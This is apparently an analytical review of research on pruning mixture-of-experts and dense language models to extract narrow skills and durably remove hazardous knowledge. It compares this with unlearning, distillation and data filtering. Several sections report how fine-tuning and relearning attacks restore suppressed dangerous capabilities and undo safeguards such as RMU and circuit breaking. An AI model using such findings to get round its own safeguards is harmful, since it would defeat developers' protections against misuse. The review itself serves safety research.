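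How separable a skill appears also depends on the component. Whole matrices showed no useful specialisation, attention heads showed a little, and neurons showed considerably more, while removing tiny sets of weights or directions could disable a skill outright. We would expect this if skills overlap within neurons, but the comparison isn't controlled, because only Pochinkov and Schoots tested several kinds of component on the same models, and the teams that used weights and directions also used harsher tests of the lost skill. Finer components also give a search more freedom. A trained correction like SCALPEL's can teach a model to avoid right answers, so its success may be weak evidence of where the skill was.

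Which two skills are being separated probably matters at least as much. With the same method and kind of component, code separated fairly well from general text, but Python separated poorly from other code. Dangerous knowledge is usually closer to the second case, because it is closely related to legitimate knowledge of the same subject.

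## Are mixture-of-experts models easier to cut down to one skill?

In a dense model, a developer has to search for the parts that matter to a skill. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, called experts, and anyone running it can see which experts the router picks for each token. If programming and virology used different experts, a developer could extract the programming skill just by deleting the virology experts.

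### Routing, and how researchers rank experts

At each layer, the router gives every expert a score for the current token. The model runs only the k experts with the highest scores and rescales those scores to add up to 1. If g_j(x) is the resulting weight of expert j on token x, called its gate, and f_j(x) is that expert's output, then the layer's output is

h(x) = Σ g_j(x) · f_j(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

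Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 40 of these layers. In each layer, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one shared expert runs for every token. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reports that the routed experts hold about 90% of the model's weights. Each token uses only about 3% of these experts, but all of them have to fit in memory, so most people who prune experts do it to run a large model on a smaller computer.

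Deleting an expert removes its weights and its row in the router. The router then sends tokens that would have gone to that expert to the next-best remaining one. This helps the model keep the wanted skill, but it may make unwanted skills harder to remove, because the replacement might work well enough in the deleted expert's place.

Researchers usually rank experts on calibration data and delete the lowest. One common score is routing mass, an expert's average gate over all N tokens, counting zero whenever the router did not choose it:

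routing mass(j) = (1/N) Σ g_j(x)

Another is REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REAP the Experts*. It multiplies the gate by the size of the expert's output and averages only over the N_j tokens that the expert handled:

REAP(j) = (1/N_j) Σ g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖

Suppose expert A handles half of all tokens, with a gate of 0.1 and outputs of size 1. Expert B handles one token in 100, with a gate of 0.3 and outputs of size 4. A's routing mass is 0.05 and B's is 0.003, so pruning by routing mass would remove B first. Pruning by REAP score would remove A first, because A scores 0.1 and B scores 1.2. REAP can therefore keep a rarely used expert that has a large effect on the tokens it handles, even when routing mass ranks it below an expert that has a small effect on many tokens.

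Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write both scores as settings of one formula, (1/N_j^b) Σ g^α ‖f‖^β, in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*. REAP sets b, α and β to 1. Routing mass sets α to 1 and b and β to 0, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking. They found that no existing score was best for every model, calibration set and test. Like the pruning score Michaud's team used, all of these scores measure what an expert does on the calibration data, not what it could do on other data.

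### Half the experts, the same programming score

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) reports the clearest test of this approach on a recent model. Jha ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,047 samples, about 70% coding and 30% general, ranked the experts by REAP, and deleted the same number from every layer without retraining the model. Jha then tested the pruned models on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which count an answer as correct only if the program passes its tests.

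| Experts kept | Weights (billions) | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 | 0.890 | 0.772 | 5.38 | 5.20 |
| 75% | 27.0 | 0.890 | 0.759 | 5.42 | 5.80 |
| 50% | 19.0 | 0.896 | 0.728 | 5.49 | 12.00 |
| 37.5% | 15.0 | 0.860 | 0.733 | 5.89 | 30.99 |
| 25% | 10.9 | 0.787 | 0.659 | 5.45 | 30.92 |

With half the experts removed, the HumanEval+ score rose from 0.890 to 0.896, a gain of one problem out of 164, which Jha treats as noise. The MBPP+ score fell from 0.772 to 0.728, a loss of 17 problems out of 378. That loss is statistically significant, so the cut slightly weakened even the model's programming. The model still kept an impressive share of its skill without any recovery training. Siam and colleagues' dense coding model lost far more from a smaller cut, although the models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

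Most of the damage was to general chat, where perplexity rose from 5.20 to 12.00. This means the typical probability the model gave the right token (the geometric mean) fell from about 19% to about 8%. A model that had lost all its knowledge of language would guess evenly across its vocabulary, and its perplexity would equal the vocabulary's size, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in current models. By this measure, the pruned model's general ability is degraded but far from gone. But the average could hide a total loss in some subjects and almost none in others.

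The method was also set up to keep some general ability, since 614 of the 2,047 calibration samples were general text. These samples may have more influence than their 30% share suggests, because REAP averages each expert's score only over the tokens that expert handled. An expert used only for the general samples could therefore rank as high as one that handled code all the time. A developer who wanted a narrow model would leave the general samples out.

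### Leaving out the general text

In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) pruned the same Qwen model for biomedicine and compared the two kinds of calibration. Their general tests covered instruction following, school maths, programming and broad knowledge.

| Experts removed | Calibration data | Medical multiple choice | General ability |
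|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Biomedical | 0.838 | 0.689 |
| 50% | Biomedical and general | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| 75% | Biomedical | 0.665 | 0.387 |
| 75% | Biomedical and general | 0.563 | 0.597 |

Leaving out the general text clearly made the model narrower and, with half the experts removed, did not lower its medical score. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of calibration data can reduce other abilities. But a model with half its experts, all chosen for biomedical work, still scored 0.689 on tests that were mostly unrelated to medicine. Removing more experts lowered this score further, but also lowered the medical score considerably.

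Deleting experts seems to harm factual knowledge more than reasoning. In *RAZOR*, Song and Zheng (2026) deleted half of the same Qwen model's experts after calibrating on seven kinds of text, including maths. Its score on competition maths fell only from 76.3 to 75.0, while its score on graduate-level knowledge questions fell from 62.8 to 49.2. Lasby and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion weights. Halving its experts reduced its average coding score only from 0.631 to 0.624, but its multiple-choice score fell from 0.780 to 0.643. This is mildly encouraging if the dangerous part of a capability is specialist knowledge, though the Qwen model kept nearly four fifths of its knowledge score.

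Song and Zheng's method also shows how the aims of compression and safety diverge. They estimate how well the remaining experts can make up for a deleted one. In the simplest version, without a replacement from the router, deleting expert j changes the layer's output by

g_j / (1 − g_j) · ‖f_j − h‖,

so an expert is cheap to lose if it has a small gate or its output is close to the mixture h. They delete the experts with the lowest scores. That is sensible for compression, but it means choosing the deletions that change the model least.

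The biomedical study also found failures in the wanted skill that did not show up in ordinary scores. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, kept 96.9% of its overall score on biomedical writing tasks after losing half its experts. But when it summarised related research, one of those tasks, the share of outputs with invented content rose from 10.5% with 37.5% of the experts removed to 17.3% with half removed. A Qwen3 model that had lost only a quarter of its experts wrote "mg/ml" where the source had "ng/ml", a millionfold error. A hospital would need to check for mistakes like these before testing what else its model could do.

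### The best ranking depends on the model

Jha repeated the coding experiment on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 128 experts in each of 30 layers. These are the HumanEval+ scores with half the experts removed:

| How the experts were ranked | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, no pruning | 0.890 | 0.927 |
| REAP | 0.896 | 0.762 |
| Routing mass | 0.872 | 0.890 |
| Contrast between code and general text | 0.201 | 0.640 |
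| Random | 0.311 | 0.091 |

Choosing experts by REAP worked best on Qwen but did much worse than choosing them by routing mass on Gemma. When only a quarter of the experts remained, routing mass broke the Qwen model completely and REAP broke the Gemma one. Jha doesn't explain the difference, since the two designs differ in several ways. As with the parity networks, the methods need to be tested on each model separately.

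The contrast score matters most for safety, because it was the only one designed to separate programming from everything else. Jha defined an expert's flow F as its average gated output size per token, and ranked experts by

F(coding mix) / (F(general text) + ε),

where ε again prevents division by zero. An expert that was equally important for both kinds of text scored about 1, while a coding specialist scored much higher. Keeping the specialists ruined the Qwen model, which fell into repetition on real tasks. Jha's explanation is that the ranking discarded experts that do a lot of work on every kind of text, such as handling syntax and formatting. A milder version, which used the contrast mainly to choose between experts with similar flow, did better but still scored only 0.470 with a quarter of the experts left, against 0.787 for REAP.

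Many of the experts that a model needs for programming are also needed for everything else it does. A developer who keeps them so that the model can still program also keeps part of what its other skills depend on.

The random selections showed that perplexity can be misleading. The randomly pruned Qwen model had a perplexity of 4.82 on code, better than the full model's 5.38, but it solved only 31% of the HumanEval+ problems. A perplexity test supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so it doesn't measure how mistakes accumulate when the model writes a program by itself.

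Perplexity can also rise without a measurable loss of skill. When Jha pruned Gemma by routing mass, its code perplexity rose by half, from 12.2 to 18.5, but its programming scores were statistically indistinguishable from the full model's. Some general skills could therefore remain largely intact despite a rise in general-chat perplexity from 5.20 to 12.00. General-chat perplexity was also Jha's only measure of what the coding models had lost outside coding, and Jha calls it a coarse proxy.

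### Do experts correspond to skills?

Experts look quite specialised, judging by the router's choices. Chen and Yao recorded the routing of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on code and on Wikipedia text. In each layer, the 64 experts used most for code overlapped by only 16% with the 64 used most for Wikipedia, less than the 25% expected by chance. Keeping the half used most for code preserved 81% of the routing mass on code, whereas keeping the half used most for Wikipedia preserved 38% of it. Very few experts were unused, since almost all handled some tokens of both kinds.

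But these figures describe where the router sends tokens, not what the model can do without those experts. Jha checked this for the Qwen model that kept a quarter of its experts. On the coding problems, the full model sent roughly 49–60% of its routing mass to experts that the pruned model lacked, yet the pruned model still solved 79% of the HumanEval+ problems. The share of routing mass going to the missing experts differed by only one percentage point between the problems the pruned model failed and those it solved, which could easily be chance.

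Jha concludes that heavy pruning causes a general loss of capacity and does not delete particular abilities. I think this is the most worrying result here for anyone hoping to remove a skill by deleting its experts, because experts that had carried half of a skill's traffic were mostly replaceable.

One reason may be that skills don't divide along the boundaries between experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the neurons inside the experts of six models and identified the 6.25% that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind, such as medicine or code, shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. The neurons for one subject were in experts that also served other subjects. Deleting an expert therefore tends to remove parts of several skills without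 fully removing any of them.

*Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also argues for cutting inside experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model, removing half the experts wrecked maths and programming performance under every established method tested for ranking them. Switching off 12 of about 1.35 million neurons cut the model's school maths score from 35.9% to 0.8%, while its average on knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

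The 12 neurons are probably not specific to maths. The programming score also fell, from 28.6% to 10.7%, and the neurons supported an attention pattern that keeps long answers stable. The model may have lost its ability to write long answers of any kind, which the knowledge tests didn't require because they were multiple choice and needed only one token.

Jha attributes the collapse under whole-expert pruning to testing a model on skills outside its calibration data. That can't be the full explanation, because He's team calibrated on school maths and maths still collapsed. The model probably matters too. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 percentage points when only the best quarter of its experts were kept for each subject, compared with one point for a model trained to group its experts by subject. Other developers deliberately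 add experts to hold hazardous knowledge, but the experts in ordinary models form without such a plan.

### Extracting a translator

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) have come closest to the hospital's model, in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers of 32 experts and uses four experts per layer for each token. For calibration, they had it translate English passages into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. They ranked the experts by routing mass and kept more of them in layers where routing differed most between languages.

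They measured quality with xCOMET, an automatic score from 0 to 1. The averages below cover translation in both directions between English and five languages: German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin.

| Experts removed | Recovery training | Weights (billions) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20.9 | 0.942 |
| 50% | None | 11.3 | 0.930 |
| 68.75% | None | 7.8 | 0.859 |
| 68.75% | 10,000 examples | 7.8 | 0.904 |
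| 75% | 10,000 examples | 6.6 | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | 10,000 examples | 4.2 | 0.871 |

Removing half the experts lowered the translation score by only 0.012. But heavy pruning is not obviously the best way to get a small translator. Google's TranslateGemma scored 0.945 on the same test with 4.3 billion weights, about the same size as the smallest pruned model.

Translation held up about as well for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which weren't used to choose the experts, as for the calibration languages, which were. When Martin and colleagues chose experts separately for each calibration language and removed half, the selections for any two languages overlapped heavily. On average, 79% of the experts kept for either language were kept for both, compared with 44% for random selections. They take this as evidence of shared machinery for translation.

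This matters for safety because an extracted model can keep skills that its calibration data didn't cover. A developer who asked for four languages would have got at least seven. The extra languages are closely related to the wanted skill, so this doesn't show that an unrelated skill such as programming would also survive. But the knowledge a hospital would worry about is closely related to medical translation, so it might survive too.

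The most heavily pruned model is more troubling, because anyone who tested it before recovery training would have concluded that it could not translate. Removing 87.5% of the experts left only four in each layer, so the router always selected all four. At that stage, the model produced an error on every input.

The researchers trained the pruned model on 10,000 of the original model's translations, and its quality score rose to 0.871. All the examples were translations from English into the other five languages, yet translation into English recovered best, reaching 0.930 compared with the original's 0.958. The examples included Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, so this result doesn't show whether translation would recover for languages left out of the training. The researchers also didn't train a network with random weights as a control. Still, 10,000 examples are far too few to teach a new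 network to translate between English and five languages, so most of what the model needed must have survived the pruning. A relearning test would have revealed this surviving ability, which the pruned model's answers could not show.

Martin and colleagues suggest that heavy pruning mainly disrupts a model's ability to carry out a task. Their pruned models often looped, produced malformed text or never reached a final answer, but the translations they completed could still be good. Jha found a similar result in a follow-up, *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), which removed three quarters of the experts from a 122-billion-weight reasoning model. The pruned model got stuck repeating itself on 44 of 120 programming problems, while the full model, stored at the same numerical precision, never did. On a separate set of 130 problems, with a setting that discouraged repetition,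 the pruned model solved 89 on the first attempt. Stopping failed attempts and allowing up to three attempts per problem raised this to 104 without changing the model's weights.

Recovery training can restore general ability along with the wanted skill. Jha took the Qwen model that kept a quarter of its experts and trained it for under three hours, adjusting less than 1% of its weights and leaving the experts unchanged. Its HumanEval+ score rose from 0.787 to 0.841, and its perplexity on general chat fell from 30.9 to 9.4, lower than that of the model that kept half its experts and had no recovery training. Some of the training prompts were general because they came from the same mixture as the calibration data, and a purely coding set might have restored less general ability.

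Martin's team tested only translation. Their smallest model has a fifth of the original's weights and has surely lost much of the original's ability, but they did not test whether it could still write code or answer a question about virology.

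## Does pruning remove a capability or only suppress it?

Martin and colleagues cut a translation model down to an eighth of its experts. The pruned model failed on every input, but a short run of retraining restored most of its skill. Unlike most ways of making a model forget, pruning permanently deletes weights. Retraining can still restore a skill, however, if the remaining weights hold most of what it needs.

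Pruning sometimes suppresses an answer without removing it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines 560 questions that pruned models got wrong when they always chose the most likely next token. When the models gave ten sampled answers to each question, at least one was right for about 31% of the questions. Ten attempts would correct some failures in any model, but the figure for unpruned models was lower, at 19.5%. In many cases, pruning had apparently only made the right answer less likely than a wrong one.

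A pruned model may also lose the ability to answer questions properly before it loses the knowledge. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B by increasing amounts. With 30% removed, its score for following instructions had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41. Its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning fell more slowly, and was still over half the original level with 50% removed. In a related experiment on pruned Llama models, recovery training on general instructions helped slightly more than training on maths problems, even for maths. We would expect this if the models had kept much of their maths ability, though the gains were tiny. If a pruned model responds to virology questions with nonsense, it may therefore still have the knowledge and have lost only the ability to reply.

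Other skills need some rebuilding. The network may hold a second copy of the skill, as in the addition networks that Csordás's team studied, or it may have backup heads that matter only once the main ones are gone. Pruning may also have removed the last steps of a computation but left the early features they used, so the network only has to relearn how to combine them. Neurons that serve other functions can also take on new ones.

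### A concept that came back

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed one concept, the names of places, from small language models and found that it returned after retraining. They fine-tuned DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT), DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label the people, places and organisations in news text. To find the neurons for places, they compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words. They set the half of the neurons with the largest differences to zero, then retrained the models on the same task.

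The scores below combine how many names a model finds with how many of its labels are right, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

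DistilBERT lost nearly all of its performance after pruning and regained nearly all of it within two passes of retraining. Its representation of place names also moved toward earlier layers. The last layer held 22% of the neurons most sensitive to place names before pruning and 9% after retraining, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

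The neurons that took over the deleted concept had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron first responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes its strongest responses included "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to both "Malaysian" and "Bronze". Lo's team caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose. But if neurons pick up the deleted concept while keeping their old roles, pruning it a second time will probably do more damage to the model's other capabilities.

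These results are good evidence that surviving neurons can take on a deleted concept, but weak evidence that the pruned models still contained it. The retraining data included thousands of labelled place names. DistilBERT originally needed only three passes to learn the task, so relearning it in two is not especially fast. DistilGPT2 scored higher after retraining than it had before pruning, so it must have learned something new. Removing random neurons also reduced its performance more than removing the supposed place neurons, which suggests the ranking missed much of what the task depended on.

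### Testing without reteaching

Retraining a model on a deleted skill may teach it the skill again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some facts and testing on others. Take a model that has supposedly forgotten the years in which 1,000 events happened. The tester trains it on the years of 800 events and asks about the other 200. Knowing the year of one event is almost no help in dating an unrelated one, so a model with no stored years should still be guessing. If it answers correctly, the 200 years must still have been in its weights, and the training only made the model give them again.

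Deeb and Roger also define what complete removal would mean. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so they estimate it from accuracy on the held-out facts.

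They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, none of which deletes weights. One trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads such text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. In each test, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on 628 questions and held out 157. They gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

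recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts) / (original model's accuracy on them).

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This held for dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge, all learned in the model's original training. The rate slightly overstates recovery because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. If the original model scores 75% and the unlearned one 66%, the rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has only 82% of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. On the dates, much stronger unlearning with RMU severely damaged the model's other abilities and still left most of the forgotten answers recoverable.

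As a control, Deeb and Roger tried the retraining on facts a model had never learned. They invented random names and birth years and trained the model on some of the pairs. Its accuracy on the rest never exceeded 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. The retraining therefore does little to create knowledge that a model lacks, which supports the logic of the test.

The one encouraging result also came from the invented birthdays. When the researchers taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Experiments that add knowledge by fine-tuning and then remove it may therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge from a model's original training.

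A high recovery rate shows that the facts were still stored, but a low one does not prove that they are gone. Each fact could be hidden in a different place, so recovering some would not help recover the rest. The test also suits facts better than skills. Learning to write one program helps with writing another, so a tester cannot divide programming into unrelated halves. For a skill, the tester needs to compare the model's relearning speed with the learning speed of a model that never had the skill.

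### What happens when the weights are gone

Researchers have since investigated why unlearning is so easy to undo. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning can create neurons that block the unwanted knowledge but leave it in place. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions in a model's internal states, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Its proposed method also changes weaker directions, and those changes mostly survived retraining.

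In the small network studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a suppressed feature could remain just below the threshold at which an output neuron switches on. Restoring a single number, the neuron's bias, exposed part of the feature again. The paper does not claim that language models work the same way.

Deleting weights can suppress a capability without removing it, by disabling one step the model needs to use it. That seems to have happened in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. The researchers set at most one weight in 100,000 to zero, and the models produced far fewer harmful answers, even when prevented from refusing. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples then largely restored the behaviour. A few examples could not have taught the models everything in the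 answers that returned, so much of the knowledge must have survived. But the recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the form of harmful instructions without any usable content. When the researchers tried the same method on factual knowledge, they could not remove it without harming other abilities.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, come closest to a relearning test on current models with experts deleted. Unlike in ordinary pruning, they trained extra experts to take over the hazardous knowledge before deleting them. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge relevant to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%.

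Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 83.2% before the deletion and 62.9% after it. Jin's team then applied RMU, which lowered the score to 32.4%. When they fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly what it had been after the deletion alone. A second model, Intern-S2, scored 64.3% after deletion, 29.6% after RMU and 64.6% after fine-tuning. When the team applied RMU to the original Qwen model without deleting anything, fine-tuning raised its score from 41.6% to 78.8%.

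The fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression but not the effect of the deletion. If so, this is evidence that deleting weights can remove something that unlearning only hides. But the deletion accounted for only 20 of the 51 points by which Qwen's score had fallen, even though the team had prepared the experts for it. The third model, Gemma 4, fits this pattern less well, because it scored 55.7% after fine-tuning, well below its 70.2% after deletion alone. Qwen's final score stayed lower, at 42.8%, when the team fine-tuned it before deleting the experts. None of this fine-tuning was meant to restore biology knowledge, so a determined attacker would probably recover more of it.

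None of these models was extracted in the strict sense, with a mask chosen only for the wanted task. Studies of strictly extracted models have mostly retrained them on the wanted task, which measures retention. Siam and colleagues did this with their coding models, and in one case the versions that had lost 10% or 15% of their neurons ended up performing better than the version that had lost 5%. The amount deleted therefore does not reliably predict even how much of the wanted skill will return. The parity networks are still the most direct evidence on unwanted skills, and in those networks DEF often came back after plain pruning.

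### Starting again with fresh weights

If the inherited weights are the problem, a developer could discard them and keep only the behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with small models, first in an idealised case. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two matched almost perfectly. They also trained a network that started from random weights to do the same.

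The two students now behaved alike. But when Lee's team fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened when the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. This is strong evidence that a model's answers cannot show whether a capability is gone, since only one of the students still had Korean in its weights.

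In practice, a developer would not have a perfect English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh network. The teacher's outputs no longer reveal its Korean ability, so the student has little of it to copy. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The quality of the unlearning mattered, however. In arithmetic, the teacher made with RMU solved only 62% of the wanted problems and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted ones. The best teacher solved 80% of the wanted problems and 1.3% of the unwanted ones, and its student resisted relearning better.

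Training a fresh network is expensive, so the team also tried resetting the old one partway. Their method, UNDO, damages every weight in the unlearned model and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights like those used to start training, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. The unlearned model then teaches the damaged one until it regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the wanted skill or the training data runs out.

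Lee's team measured durability on a scale where 0 means no better than ordinary unlearning and 1 means as good as a model trained without the unwanted data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Each P is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation used for repair, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. In these experiments, UNDO at its strongest was as robust as the model trained on filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much computation as training that model from scratch. It saved much more on labeling, since it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

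The results were weaker on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. A milder version of UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% and was not clearly better than other methods. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the small-model results will hold at full scale.

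In principle, the approach suits extraction well. A developer could prune a general model down to a translator, then distil it into a new network using only translation texts. The new network could learn only as much virology as those texts and the pruned model's answers revealed. But it would have to be trained from scratch, without the benefit of inherited weights.

Heavy pruning followed by recovery training also damages a model and then repairs it, so it may already provide some of the same durability as UNDO. I expect it to provide less, because UNDO damages the whole model, while pruning leaves the highest-rated parts untouched, and those parts often serve other skills too. Lee's team did not test pruned models.

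### Models that never learned the subject

Data filtering keeps unwanted material out of training, so that the capability doesn't have to be removed later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers listed terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged documents containing at least two of them. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A looser version kept flagged documents in the final phase of training if a classifier classified them as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

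O'Brien's team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models strongly resisted this training throughout, and withstood over ten times as much of it as the safeguards the team had added to an unfiltered model. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

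However, these models were fairly weak. The team stopped increasing the amount of training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore relied on harder versions of the test, which removed questions that other models could guess or hid the competing answers. A more capable filtered model might learn the missing subject faster because it would better understand text about it.

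A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can also still use information about it in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences worked against fine-tuning together with a helpful passage. The hospital's translator would have the same weakness, since it has to process whatever text someone gives it.

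The evidence of lasting effects is stronger for filtering training data than for pruning, but developers have to decide which subject to filter out before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could prune the unfiltered one for an unrelated task and compare how quickly it and the filtered ones learn the missing biology.

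## What general abilities and safeguards would an extracted model keep?

O'Brien's filtered models contained little knowledge of dangerous biology, but they could answer questions about it when the prompt included a relevant passage. Storing facts and using them must therefore be partly separate abilities. An extracted model could lose most of its knowledge of virology and still be good at following instructions, learning from its prompt and reasoning, which would help with virology as much as with any other subject.

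### Facts usually go first

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) compared how quickly pruning damages a model's memory and its use of the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues deleted individual weights from models with up to 33 billion weights, using methods designed to keep each layer's output on sample text unchanged. The table shows roughly how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

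| Task | Weights they could delete |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with a passage that contains the answer | 50–60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts the real fact | 70% |
| Learning an invented rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The contradictory passages are the best test, because a model that answered from memory would get those questions wrong. Smaller models trained in the ordinary way showed the same pattern. A 13-billion-weight model recalled noticeably fewer facts than a 30-billion-weight one from the same family, but a 6.7-billion-weight model was nearly as good as the largest at answering from a passage. Jin's team conjecture that storing each additional fact takes more weights, whereas a fairly small set of weights is enough for learning from any prompt.

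The same split appears in newer models. When Song and Zheng halved the experts in Qwen3.6, its competition maths barely suffered but its knowledge score fell by about a fifth. Hard reasoning isn't always so robust, however. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These are the scores of a 70-billion-weight Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output:

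| Weights deleted | Linked facts, from memory | Competition maths | Logic | Puzzles about time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Memory collapsed first and competition maths soon after, while easier reasoning lasted much longer. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each score comes from a single run.

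Pruned models may keep some reasoning ability that their test scores don't show. Nguyen, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several reasoning models and retested them on maths problems that the full models had solved. A seven-billion-weight model with 60% of its weights removed still solved 77.8% of these problems, gave a wrong final answer to 5.4%, and never finished the other 16.8%. Of all its unfinished attempts at the maths test, 41% already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then repeated itself until it reached its output limit. Quadrupling the limit barely improved accuracy on a harder test.

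Nguyen and colleagues next compared the model's internal states in attempts that finished and attempts that looped. Adding the average difference to the model's internal state while it ran made more attempts finish and raised accuracy, without changing any weights. A developer who saw scores collapse after pruning could easily conclude that a model no longer reasoned well, and someone else could then recover part of that reasoning with a small adjustment. But heavy pruning causes other damage besides looping. At 70% pruning, the model became much worse at recognising where to stop.

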